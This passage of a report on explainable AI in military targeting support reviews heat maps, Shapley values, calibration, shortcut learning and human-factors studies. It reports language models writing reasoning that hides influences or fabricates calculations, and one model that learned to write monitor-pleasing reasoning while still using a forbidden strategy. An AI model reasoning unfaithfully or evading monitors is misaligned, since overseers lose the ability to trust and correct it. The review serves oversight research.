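| Shape first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The analyst would see a bar of 0.45 for heat and a bar of 0.35 for shape. They add up to 0.80, exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Much of the method's appeal is that no part of the rise is left out or counted twice.

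Removing a cue can change the score by more than the length of its bar. An analyst who learns that the heat came from a bonfire behind the vehicle might subtract 0.45 from the score of 0.90 and expect 0.45. But the score without the heat is 0.30, because shape alone adds only 0.20 to the baseline of 0.10. Together, the two cues raise the score by 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects. The method splits that extra amount equally between the two bars and doesn't show it separately.

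The bars also don't show whether the vehicle is military. A tractor that has been ploughing all morning has a hot engine and a boxy outline, and could produce the same four scores and credits. The credits describe how the detector reached 0.90. Whether heat and shape are good evidence in this district depends on what other hot, boxy objects are there.

The engineers also had to decide what an image "without heat" looks like. They could set the engine to the temperature of the surrounding field or to the average temperature of all vehicles, and the choice can change the credits. Each added cue doubles the number of scores needed, from four for two cues to more than a million for 20, so practical software estimates the credits from a sample of combinations.

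### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. *Interpretable machine learning* uses the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns what income would have been enough. In the drone example, the analyst might see the farmyard image with the mud smoothed over, next to a score that has dropped from 0.94 to 0.35.

To produce a counterfactual, software looks for the smallest change to the image that takes the detector's score below the cut-off. Counterfactuals are in one respect easier to trust than heat maps, because anyone can feed the edited image back into the detector and confirm the new score.

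It is hard to choose which change to report. Under the simple rule from earlier, 0.5 × outline + 0.3 × track marks + 0.2 × engine heat, a vehicle with a clear outline, clear tracks and a cold engine scores 0.8. If the cut-off is 0.6, the vehicle drops off the list when its outline rating falls just below 0.6 or its track rating just below 0.33. The change to the outline is smaller, so the software would report that one, and the analyst might never learn that a lower track rating could also have taken the vehicle off the list. For a deep network, the smallest change may be a speckle over the whole image, too faint for a person to see. Engineers usually restrict the search to realistic edits, but then the explanation partly reflects their idea of what is realistic.

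Counterfactuals are also the explanations an enemy would most want, because they show how to get a vehicle off the list.

### Confidence scores

The score of 0.94 is a kind of explanation, because it indicates how strongly the analyst should believe the box. Engineers can check the score against what is actually in the images, whereas they would have to check a heat map against the model itself. To do this, they collect boxes whose correct labels are known and count how many of those scored near 0.94 are right.

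Suppose the engineers find 1,000 boxes that scored about 0.94, and only 800 contain military vehicles. The detector is overconfident. A common remedy is to divide every z, the weighted sum behind each score, by the same number, which the engineers choose so that the scores fit the known answers. The farmyard box has a z of 2.75. If the engineers divide by 2, its z becomes 1.375 and its score becomes 0.80. The order of the list stays the same, but the analyst sees scores that better match how often the boxes contain military vehicles.

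But the correction is based on particular images. If the engineers used spring images and the air force flies in a dry August, the scores may no longer be accurate. Perhaps only half of the boxes marked 0.80 now contain military vehicles. The operator can't tell this from the screen, because the last step turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1, even the sum for an image unlike anything in the training set. Engineers can recalibrate with local images, but first somebody has to find out what those images really showed, and an air force at war has little of that information.

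### Interpretable models and the price of accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people should use models they can follow for high-stakes decisions, rather than try to explain opaque ones. One of Rudin's arguments is that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, so nobody would need the opaque version. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which.

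A proxy model can match a system's outputs without showing how the system produces them. Engineers build a proxy by feeding many inputs to an opaque system and fitting a simpler model to its outputs. A proxy for the detector might use only the vehicle's outline and agree with the detector on nearly every test image. But if tanks and mud always appeared together in those images, the detector could be relying on the mud and their answers would still match.

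Rudin disputes the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate, calling it a myth for many problems, particularly those where the data come as a table of meaningful columns. In the best-known example, a few rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending.

Images are harder because no column in a grid of pixels means "gun barrel", so a model has to construct such features itself. *Interpretable machine learning* mentions spotting anomalies in video footage as a task where a simpler method may not perform as well, though it also reports the view that people can often replace a complex model with a simpler one without losing accuracy. A compromise is to use separate networks to detect tracks, a barrel and a hull, then combine their scores with a simple formula. An analyst who saw a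 barrel score of 0.05 on the farmyard box would have a good reason to look again, even without knowing how the barrel network works.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have trained networks in which most of the weights are zero and found compact, readable circuits inside them. But such a network has to be much larger than an ordinary one to perform as well, which is impractical for modern language models.

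However, there is some evidence that the same change can sometimes improve both a model's performance and its legibility. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, revisits an old image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that anyone could understand. After ordinary design improvements that engineers had adopted to make deep networks learn better, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. Even if every part of a network were clearly labelled, an analyst still could not follow a calculation involving a million of them.

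Whether an interpretable model is less accurate therefore seems to depend on the data. This matters for the legal argument because operators most need to see the grounds for a score when a system rates a man as a probable fighter from his calls, journeys and contacts. Much of that information fits in a table. An air force would struggle to argue that this task requires a deep network unless it had built a simpler model and compared the two.

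### Right for the wrong reason

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The mud is such a shortcut, because the detector could pass its spring tests by relying on it.

The best military evidence concerns MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles that two US defence research bodies released in the late 1990s. Researchers have used it ever since to test vehicle recognition software. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews a series of studies that found the same flaw, identical backgrounds (known as clutter) in the training and test images. One group trained a network on the clutter alone, and it still named the vehicle correctly more than 40 per cent of the time. In the standard version of the task, which has ten vehicle types, guessing would be right about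 10 per cent of the time.

Another study removed the clutter from the images shown to a classifier that had scored 98 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent it reached when the researchers hid the vehicle instead. Some of the drop may be because a vehicle on a blank background is an unfamiliar image. The result from clutter alone doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence.

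Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values to measure the flaw. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter and calculated how much each contributed to the model's classification. Any contribution from the clutter is a sign of trouble, because the background doesn't determine what the vehicle is. Researchers have since tried training on images with the background removed, and pasting vehicles onto new backgrounds. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* points out that the earlier studies all used MSTAR, mostly with small networks and single training runs, so their percentages may not carry over to newer systems. The warning against treating a high MSTAR score as a forecast of field performance still applies.

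An explanation can expose this kind of shortcut because the shortcut is in a different part of the image from the vehicle. If a faithful heat map highlights the mud, the analyst can see that something is wrong. A more direct test is to smooth out the mud and check whether the score falls. A calibration check on images from the same wet spring would not reveal the shortcut.

The fodder trucks are a harder case. Their canvas covers are part of the vehicle, so a faithful heat map of a hill farmer's truck would highlight the truck, and the Shapley bars would credit the vehicle and not the background. Nothing would look odd to an analyst who didn't know that the hill villages use canvas and that the training exercises had no civilian trucks like these. The explanation would be accurate, but the model would be wrong to treat canvas as a sign of a military vehicle, and no single image can show that.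 Counting false alarms by village would find this fault sooner than any heat map.

### The written reasoning of language models

Some decision support now uses language models, which can give reasons in ordinary sentences. Given the drone reports, the detector's list and last week's patrol notes, a model might write that the farmyard vehicle is probably military because of its size, its tracks and its position near a road. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought, and many engineers treat this as an ideal explanation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chain of thought. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of what the model had done. The proportion was higher among papers on autonomous robots, at 14 out of 37.

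Researchers test that assumption by adding a hint to a prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question without the hint, then ask again with it. The hint might be a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint very likely caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the hint appears in the model's reasoning. A military version might add to the patrol notes that the previous shift considered the farm hostile.

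In early tests, models' explanations often left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on the next question, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave hints to models trained to reason step by step. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39 per cent of the time.

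Those models are now old, and later tests show a wide spread. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 498 exam questions with six types of hint to 12 models whose weights are public. The models acknowledged between 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion, which a note from the previous shift would resemble.

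Young also used a keyword search to compare how often models acknowledged hints in their working and in their final answers. Hints came up in about 87.5 per cent of the working but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An analyst who saw only the final answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements in the working. On these figures, a cleaner interface does not justify hiding the working.

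These percentages depend partly on how the responses are classified. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness, though they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. The tests can also miss unfaithfulness, because a model that mentions the hint may still leave out another influence that nobody planted.

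### Whether the steps matter

Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by deleting a step or inserting an error and seeing whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers removed the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning, presumably because it could recall the answer without that line.

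Deleting text can produce reasoning that the model would never write, which makes the result hard to interpret. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided this by letting the model continue on its own. They stopped it after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times from that point, and measured the share of runs that reached its original answer. A step's importance is how much it changes that share. In one geometry problem, two similar-looking sentences differed greatly in importance. The share didn't change when the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, but it rose from about 52 per cent to about 94 per cent when the model later wrote that the error might be in the position of point A.

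Du and colleagues then had other language models read the reasoning and pick out the steps that mattered. These models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. A model trained specifically for the task did much better on wrong answers but was still poor on right ones. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematics, and the judges were language models, so the results don't show how well an experienced analyst would do. They still give reason to doubt that someone can read a fluent paragraph about a farmyard and tell which sentence the conclusion depends on.

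Du and colleagues found that on easy problems the model often had its answer before the first step, so the working changed little, whereas the hardest problems almost always had at least one step that mattered. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also finds that a task's difficulty affects whether the reasoning drives the answer. This suggests that written reasoning deserves more trust when a model has to work something out, such as how long a convoy needs to reach a bridge, than when it gives a quick impression and then defends it. Judging whether a vehicle "looks military" may well be the second kind of task, though nobody seems to have tested this.

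Faithfulness tests don't always agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares tests that edit the written reasoning with tests that make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step. The two are related, but not equally in both directions. A single faithfulness score therefore depends on which test the supplier chose to report.

Some training does improve the reasoning that models write. In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the reasoning training. (Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, so the result depends heavily on the test.) But when researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, it learned to write such reasoning while still using the forbidden strategy. A defence ministry that rewards suppliers for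 reasoning that reviewers find convincing could make the same mistake.

The newest models may be harder to understand from their written reasoning, which will leave more out if they need to write less down. The 3 December *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

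### Tracing the computation itself

Researchers can also examine a model's internal numbers instead of what it writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a method set out in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to ideas a person would recognise. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, then tested the graph by interfering with the original model.

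When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a heat map usually provides, because the explanation correctly predicted how changing the features would change the answer.

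The method can also show when a model's stated reasoning is false. The researchers asked the model for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate unaided, and told it that a person had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. A model can also describe its reasoning wrongly when no one has suggested an answer. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, although it had combined approximate sums with memorised results.

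Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. They also note that the substitute only approximates the original model and leaves out what determines which earlier words the model attends to. The graph therefore showed that the model had used the person's answer, but not why it had attended to it.

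A newer method produces sentences instead of graphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of internal numbers in words and another copy to rebuild the numbers from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the words must contain. The rebuilt numbers captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. The descriptions also helped the researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English questions. They suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data.

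The descriptions can also be false. Given a text about a dynasty, they might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and they read the descriptions for repeated themes. An engineer looking for a fault can do the same. In targeting, the details often matter, and a description that is right about "military vehicles" but wrong about which vehicle would be dangerous to show an analyst.

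Researchers disagree about how far this research can go. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that in one mid-sized language model, roughly 90 per cent of the neuron directions examined have one main function and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Meanwhile, the large laboratories have become less ambitious, at least for now. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, but Lindsey writes that over the past year it has shifted its priorities to research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved.

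That work requires specialists who can test several hypotheses about one output, and access to the model's internal numbers, which the supplier of a closed commercial model may not give to an air force. It might greatly help an investigator with months to spend on the farmyard strike, but no published method would let the analyst examine 288 boxes this way before the end of a shift.

### Faithful to the model

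Most of these tests compare an explanation with the model; calibration is the main exception. A perfectly faithful explanation of the detector's output for the hill farmer's truck would list a canvas cover and a boxy outline, even though the truck was full of hay. A faithful explanation can show which reason the detector used, but readers will recognize it as a poor reason only if they already know that it is.

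Little of the evidence comes from military systems. The MSTAR images do, but they are nearly thirty years old and cover a narrow range of conditions. The 2018 heat-map tests used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. The studies of written reasoning relied mainly on exam questions and mathematics, which have right answers to compare with. An air force can't assume that a method that worked in these studies will also work on drone images of farm vehicles, but it could repeat the simplest tests in a few weeks. It could train a network on its own backgrounds with the vehicles cut out, as the MSTAR researchers did, and see how often that network still finds the tanks.

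No analysts took part in these tests, so the results don't show whether explanations help an analyst reject more of the 49 false alarms. Testing that requires experiments with people. An analyst might ignore a faithful heat map or find a wrong box more convincing because of it, and even an unfaithful map might prompt a useful second look.

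## Whether explanations help people judge outputs

An explanation helps an analyst if it improves appropriate reliance. Researchers can measure this by the share of correct flags the analyst accepts and the share of wrong flags the analyst rejects. They need both rates because either is easy to raise alone. In the second district, where 49 of the detector's 67 flags are wrong, an analyst who rejected every flag without opening an image would be right 73 per cent of the time but find no military vehicles.

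Much of the research on explanations either involves no people or measures something other than how well people judge outputs. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a team there set out to count the explainable AI papers that test their methods on humans, which led to the paper *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Studies that do involve people often rely on questionnaires. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which the questions were mainly about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust.

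Trust ratings are a poor way to choose between displays, because people can report more trust in a display that helps them less. In one military experiment, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while a program recommended changes of route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, says that the second group accepted the fewest wrong recommendations and that adding the report's age cancelled the benefit. Yet *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) notes that the other two groups reported more trust in the program.

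Satisfaction can mislead in the same way. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people performed better when a display showed what the program was unsure about, but usability seemed to fall. Researchers also often test understanding by asking people to predict what a system will do next, but Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, who ran a study with 69 participants, warn that the traditional ways of scoring those predictions can mislead.

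### The three-level model

Most military research on this question concerns displays for people who supervise uncrewed vehicles. Much of it uses a model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014 through the US Army Research Laboratory. The model divides the information a program (the "agent") should show its operator into three levels. The first is what the agent is doing or proposes to do. The second is the reasons for that action, including the constraints the agent took into account. The third is the predicted outcome, its likelihood and any uncertainties.

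Suppose a planning program recommends sending a drone to look at the farmyard again. At the first level, it would show the drone and the route. At the second, it would add that this is the fastest drone with a thermal camera. At the third, it would add an arrival time of six minutes and a warning that fog might slow the drone.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test. College students defended a simulated base with air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended a first-choice plan and a backup, and the student chose between them. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the program's first choice was wrong because of information from outside the program, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

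Bhaskara gives the rates at which students accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. The last column combines the two rates, weighted by how often the program was right.

| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

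This result is very favorable to explanations. Both rates rose, and the largest gain was in catching errors. Mercado and colleagues found that the fuller displays didn't slow people down or increase their workload.

The experiment's design helps explain the result. The program made mistakes because it lacked information that the students had received in messages. A student who knew the commander's intent and could see the program's reasons was well placed to notice what was missing. The program's statements of uncertainty were also specific (for example, that it was uncertain how fog would affect speed), so students knew what to check. The analyst would be in a similar position if the detector flagged a truck at a farm and last week's patrol notes recorded a fodder delivery there. Without the notes, the same explanation would be much less useful to the analyst.

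Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display and separated uncertainty from the other projections. Performance was again best with the fullest display, but this time people took longer to decide. Bhaskara notes that the study's early report left out the statistics needed to tell whether the improvement was more than chance.

Other tests in the same research programme found limits. In one, people monitored a robotic mule that carried an infantry squad's supplies. They understood its reasoning and predicted its next state better when it displayed its expected outcomes, but adding information about uncertainty didn't help further. A second version of the convoy experiment gave participants details of both routes. Giving reasons then made little difference on average to the performance of people who described themselves as unlikely to become complacent, and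 seemed to harm the performance of those who said they were prone to it. The age of the report may have caused some of the trouble in both versions, because a participant who read that a fog report was an hour old couldn't tell whether its age made the fog a stronger or weaker reason to turn.

### Reviews of speed and workload

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) bears on the common worry that operators under pressure have no time to read explanations. It reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. Only two found that more transparency increased workload, while several found that it reduced workload. In one of the two that found an increase, the extra load seems to have come largely from having more text to read. Some groups responded faster with more transparency and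 others responded more slowly.

The review found that performance tended to improve overall, mainly when people responded to a program's proposals or supervised it and could step in. The benefits were less clear when people only monitored the program. An analyst working through the detector's list is responding to proposals, so the finding is mildly encouraging for that task.

But the review pools different kinds of performance. Some experiments counted correct decisions, and others measured how quickly people steered a drone away from danger or how many objects they found. An overall trend across these measures doesn't show whether people caught more wrong advice.

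### Better displays that increase agreement

A group at the University of Western Australia has studied that question more closely, with advice from Australia's defence science agency. In the basic task, a student picks the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The student compares them on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy would spot them, using a stated weight for each factor, and allows for conditions along the route, such as rain. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle. Its fuller display shows its calculation in bar graphs, including each condition it considered and how much it added or subtracted for that condition.

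In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each. The Recommender was wrong a quarter of the time. The following averages are for the 64 students who saw no information about the Recommender's confidence.

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
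| Time per correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The students became faster, found the work easier, trusted the program more and made better decisions overall. Their decisions improved almost entirely because they accepted correct advice more often, and they were no better at catching errors. The fuller display also made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general.

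If these rates held in the second district, an analyst using the basic display would approve strikes on about 15 of the 18 military vehicles and 14 of the 49 civilian ones, so 47 per cent of approved strikes would hit civilian vehicles. With the fuller display, the analyst would approve about 16 military and 13 civilian vehicles, and the share would fall to 45 per cent. The analyst would catch 36 of the 49 false alarms, but would need to catch 47 to keep civilian vehicles to one strike in ten. The example shows how a display could improve every average in the table and leave the farmer's risk nearly unchanged. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the rates come from students choosing vehicles, not analysts checking images.

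The result is more worrying because the explanations were completely faithful and easier to check than heat maps for a learned detector. The researchers had scripted the Recommender's errors, and the display showed them accurately. If the Recommender had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, and the student could see the rain on the map beside it.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tried to fix this by letting people choose when to see the fuller display, reasoning that people are more likely to read information they ask for. This didn't fix the problem in either of two experiments. Students asked for the fuller display on only about 40 per cent of missions. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never asked for it and 12 always did. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when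 a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

The 2025 experiments gave weaker results for the fuller display than the earlier ones had, so the group combined six of its own experiments. On average, the fuller display made people faster and more accurate, lowered their workload and raised their trust, but it didn't make them better at rejecting wrong advice and made them more biased towards agreeing. The combined result is stronger evidence than any single experiment, although all six used the same or a very similar task.

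Statements of confidence were no better. Half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. When it was somewhat confident, they rejected 74 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 64 per cent when it was highly confident. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, so the two effects cancelled out. An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter found something similar with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. The pilots were less prone to automation bias when they saw the system's changing confidence, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

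Stated confidence therefore seems to change how readily people agree with a system without helping them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. That may be why it helped less than the specific warnings in Mercado's experiment, which pointed to something a person could check. The detector's 0.94 expresses only confidence. A warning such as "The track marks may be from a tractor" would be closer to the warnings that helped more, if engineers could produce it faithfully.

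### What DARPA's programme found

From 2017 to 2021, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the largest research effort on explanations. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented the plan to potential contractors in August 2016. The plan covered explainable models, interfaces for presenting explanations, and the psychology of explanation, with test problems in data analysis and autonomy. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions a user should be able to answer, such as "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

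*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the programme's goal as systems that users can understand and "appropriately trust". This was the right goal because it allows for distrust when a system is wrong.

Its user studies had about 12,700 participants in total, according to Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA manager's 2021 summary. Around 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The other 1,900 worked with researchers guiding them. Turek's main conclusions were these:

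- People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that didn't.
- Explanations improved performance only if the task was difficult enough for people to need them.
- Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.
- Letting users give a system advice raised their trust much more than explanations did.

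The first and last concern preference and trust, so they are little evidence of whether people made better decisions. The third seems to contradict the Australian experiments, in which explanations helped people when the program was right. We can't settle the conflict by comparing numbers, because Turek's summary gives no acceptance or rejection rates for it and the programme covered many tasks and kinds of explanation. Both may be correct. Explanations may help people catch errors that are easy to see once pointed out, but do little for errors that people can find only by redoing a calculation.

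Some of the programme's projects had clear successes. In one, people used an explanation tool to look for "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to fail when a hidden trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than the automated detection systems alone. This supports Nathan Wood's view that explanations are most useful to engineers.

In another project, radiologists saw examples that showed how an algorithm had learned to detect a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. Being able to predict the answer doesn't mean they could tell when it was wrong.

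### When explanations persuade people of wrong answers

Civilian researchers have run many more experiments of this kind. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Adding explanations made no significant difference. An earlier, smaller meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues also found no benefit from adding explanations to an AI's predictions.

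Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI alone, perhaps because such people were also better at deciding when to trust the AI over their own judgement. This is more hopeful for the farmyard case, because an analyst with a clear image may well be better than the detector at recognising a tractor.

Explanations can help in some cases and harm in others, even when their average effect on accuracy is zero. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI's help improved their accuracy, but its explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people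 more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

Fluent text from language models has the same effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. When the model gave supporting details, people relied more on its answers, both correct and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check sources, and they can notice a contradiction without checking anything. For an analyst reading a model's paragraph about the farmyard, a link to the patrol report the model relied on would probably be more useful than another sentence of reasoning.

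The experiment closest to the problem of biased detectors comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the disease.

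Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A biased model reduced this by 11.3 percentage points. Adding the heat maps, which exposed the model's fault, limited the loss to 9.1 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

A heat map over the mud behind the farmyard vehicle would be a similar warning. It might be more obvious to an analyst than an odd patch on an X-ray was to these clinicians, most of whom weren't radiologists. But the study is strong evidence against assuming that a faithful heat map will be enough for a busy professional to reject a biased output.

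### The cost of checking

An explanation can expose an error only if someone checks it against the evidence, and people are more likely to do this when it is easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants. People had to find the right exit from a maze, and an AI suggested one. In simple mazes, explanations did little to stop people accepting wrong suggestions, because they could solve the maze almost as easily themselves. In very hard mazes, explanations that were quick to check made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. People relied on the AI more when explanations were harder to follow, and less when they could earn a larger reward for being right.

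This explains much of the disagreement between the other results. In the review and law-test tasks, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as answering the question, so people treat the explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Mercado's students could check a reason against a message they had just read, while the Australian students had to compare numbers on several graphs with symbols on a map. This account also fits DARPA's conclusions that explanations help only when the task is hard enough and that the effort of interpreting them can do harm.

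The results on financial incentives are less consistent. A larger reward made people in the maze studies more careful, but the threat of losing a bonus didn't lead the Australian students to ask for more information. Those students may have thought they were already being careful enough.

The quickest way to check the detector's output is often to look at the image. A box around the suspected gun barrel lets the analyst look for the barrel in a second or two, whereas a Shapley bar that attributes part of the score to heat gives them nothing to look for. The score of 0.94 for the man in the valley, based on his calls and journeys, is the hardest to check, because verifying even one of the listed reasons might take hours of other intelligence work.

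Time pressure makes checking harder. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in their group's earlier work, transparent displays didn't protect people from the effects of tight deadlines or a second task. The deadline in the 2024 experiment was 25 seconds per mission, close to the 30 seconds an analyst might have for each flag. The students usually answered in less than half that time, so they had time to check more but mostly didn't use it.

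Expertise helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not always. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right only 20 per cent of the time and the very experienced ones 46 per cent. The study included no explanations, so it doesn't show whether experts are better at judging those. Experts may also be able to check an explanation faster. For example, a former tank crewman can see at a glance that a highlighted "barrel" is an exhaust pipe.

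### Committing to a view first

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to swap an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. People who faced these obstacles accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw an explanation immediately, but they still accepted some.

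Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A procurement officer who surveyed users would probably choose a less effective one. These designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they could widen the gap between careful and careless analysts.

Removing the recommendation has mixed effects. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students did the vehicle task with and without a recommendation. Two of the three groups also saw the program's graphs and said after each choice whether the graphs were accurate. These students were better at spotting faulty graphs when the program hadn't recommended a vehicle. This suggests that a recommendation makes people look less closely at the information behind it.

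But the same students chose the right vehicle faster and more often when they had a recommendation. The graphs improved their choices only when shown with a recommendation. People who want careful scrutiny and people who want the most correct decisions could both cite this experiment.

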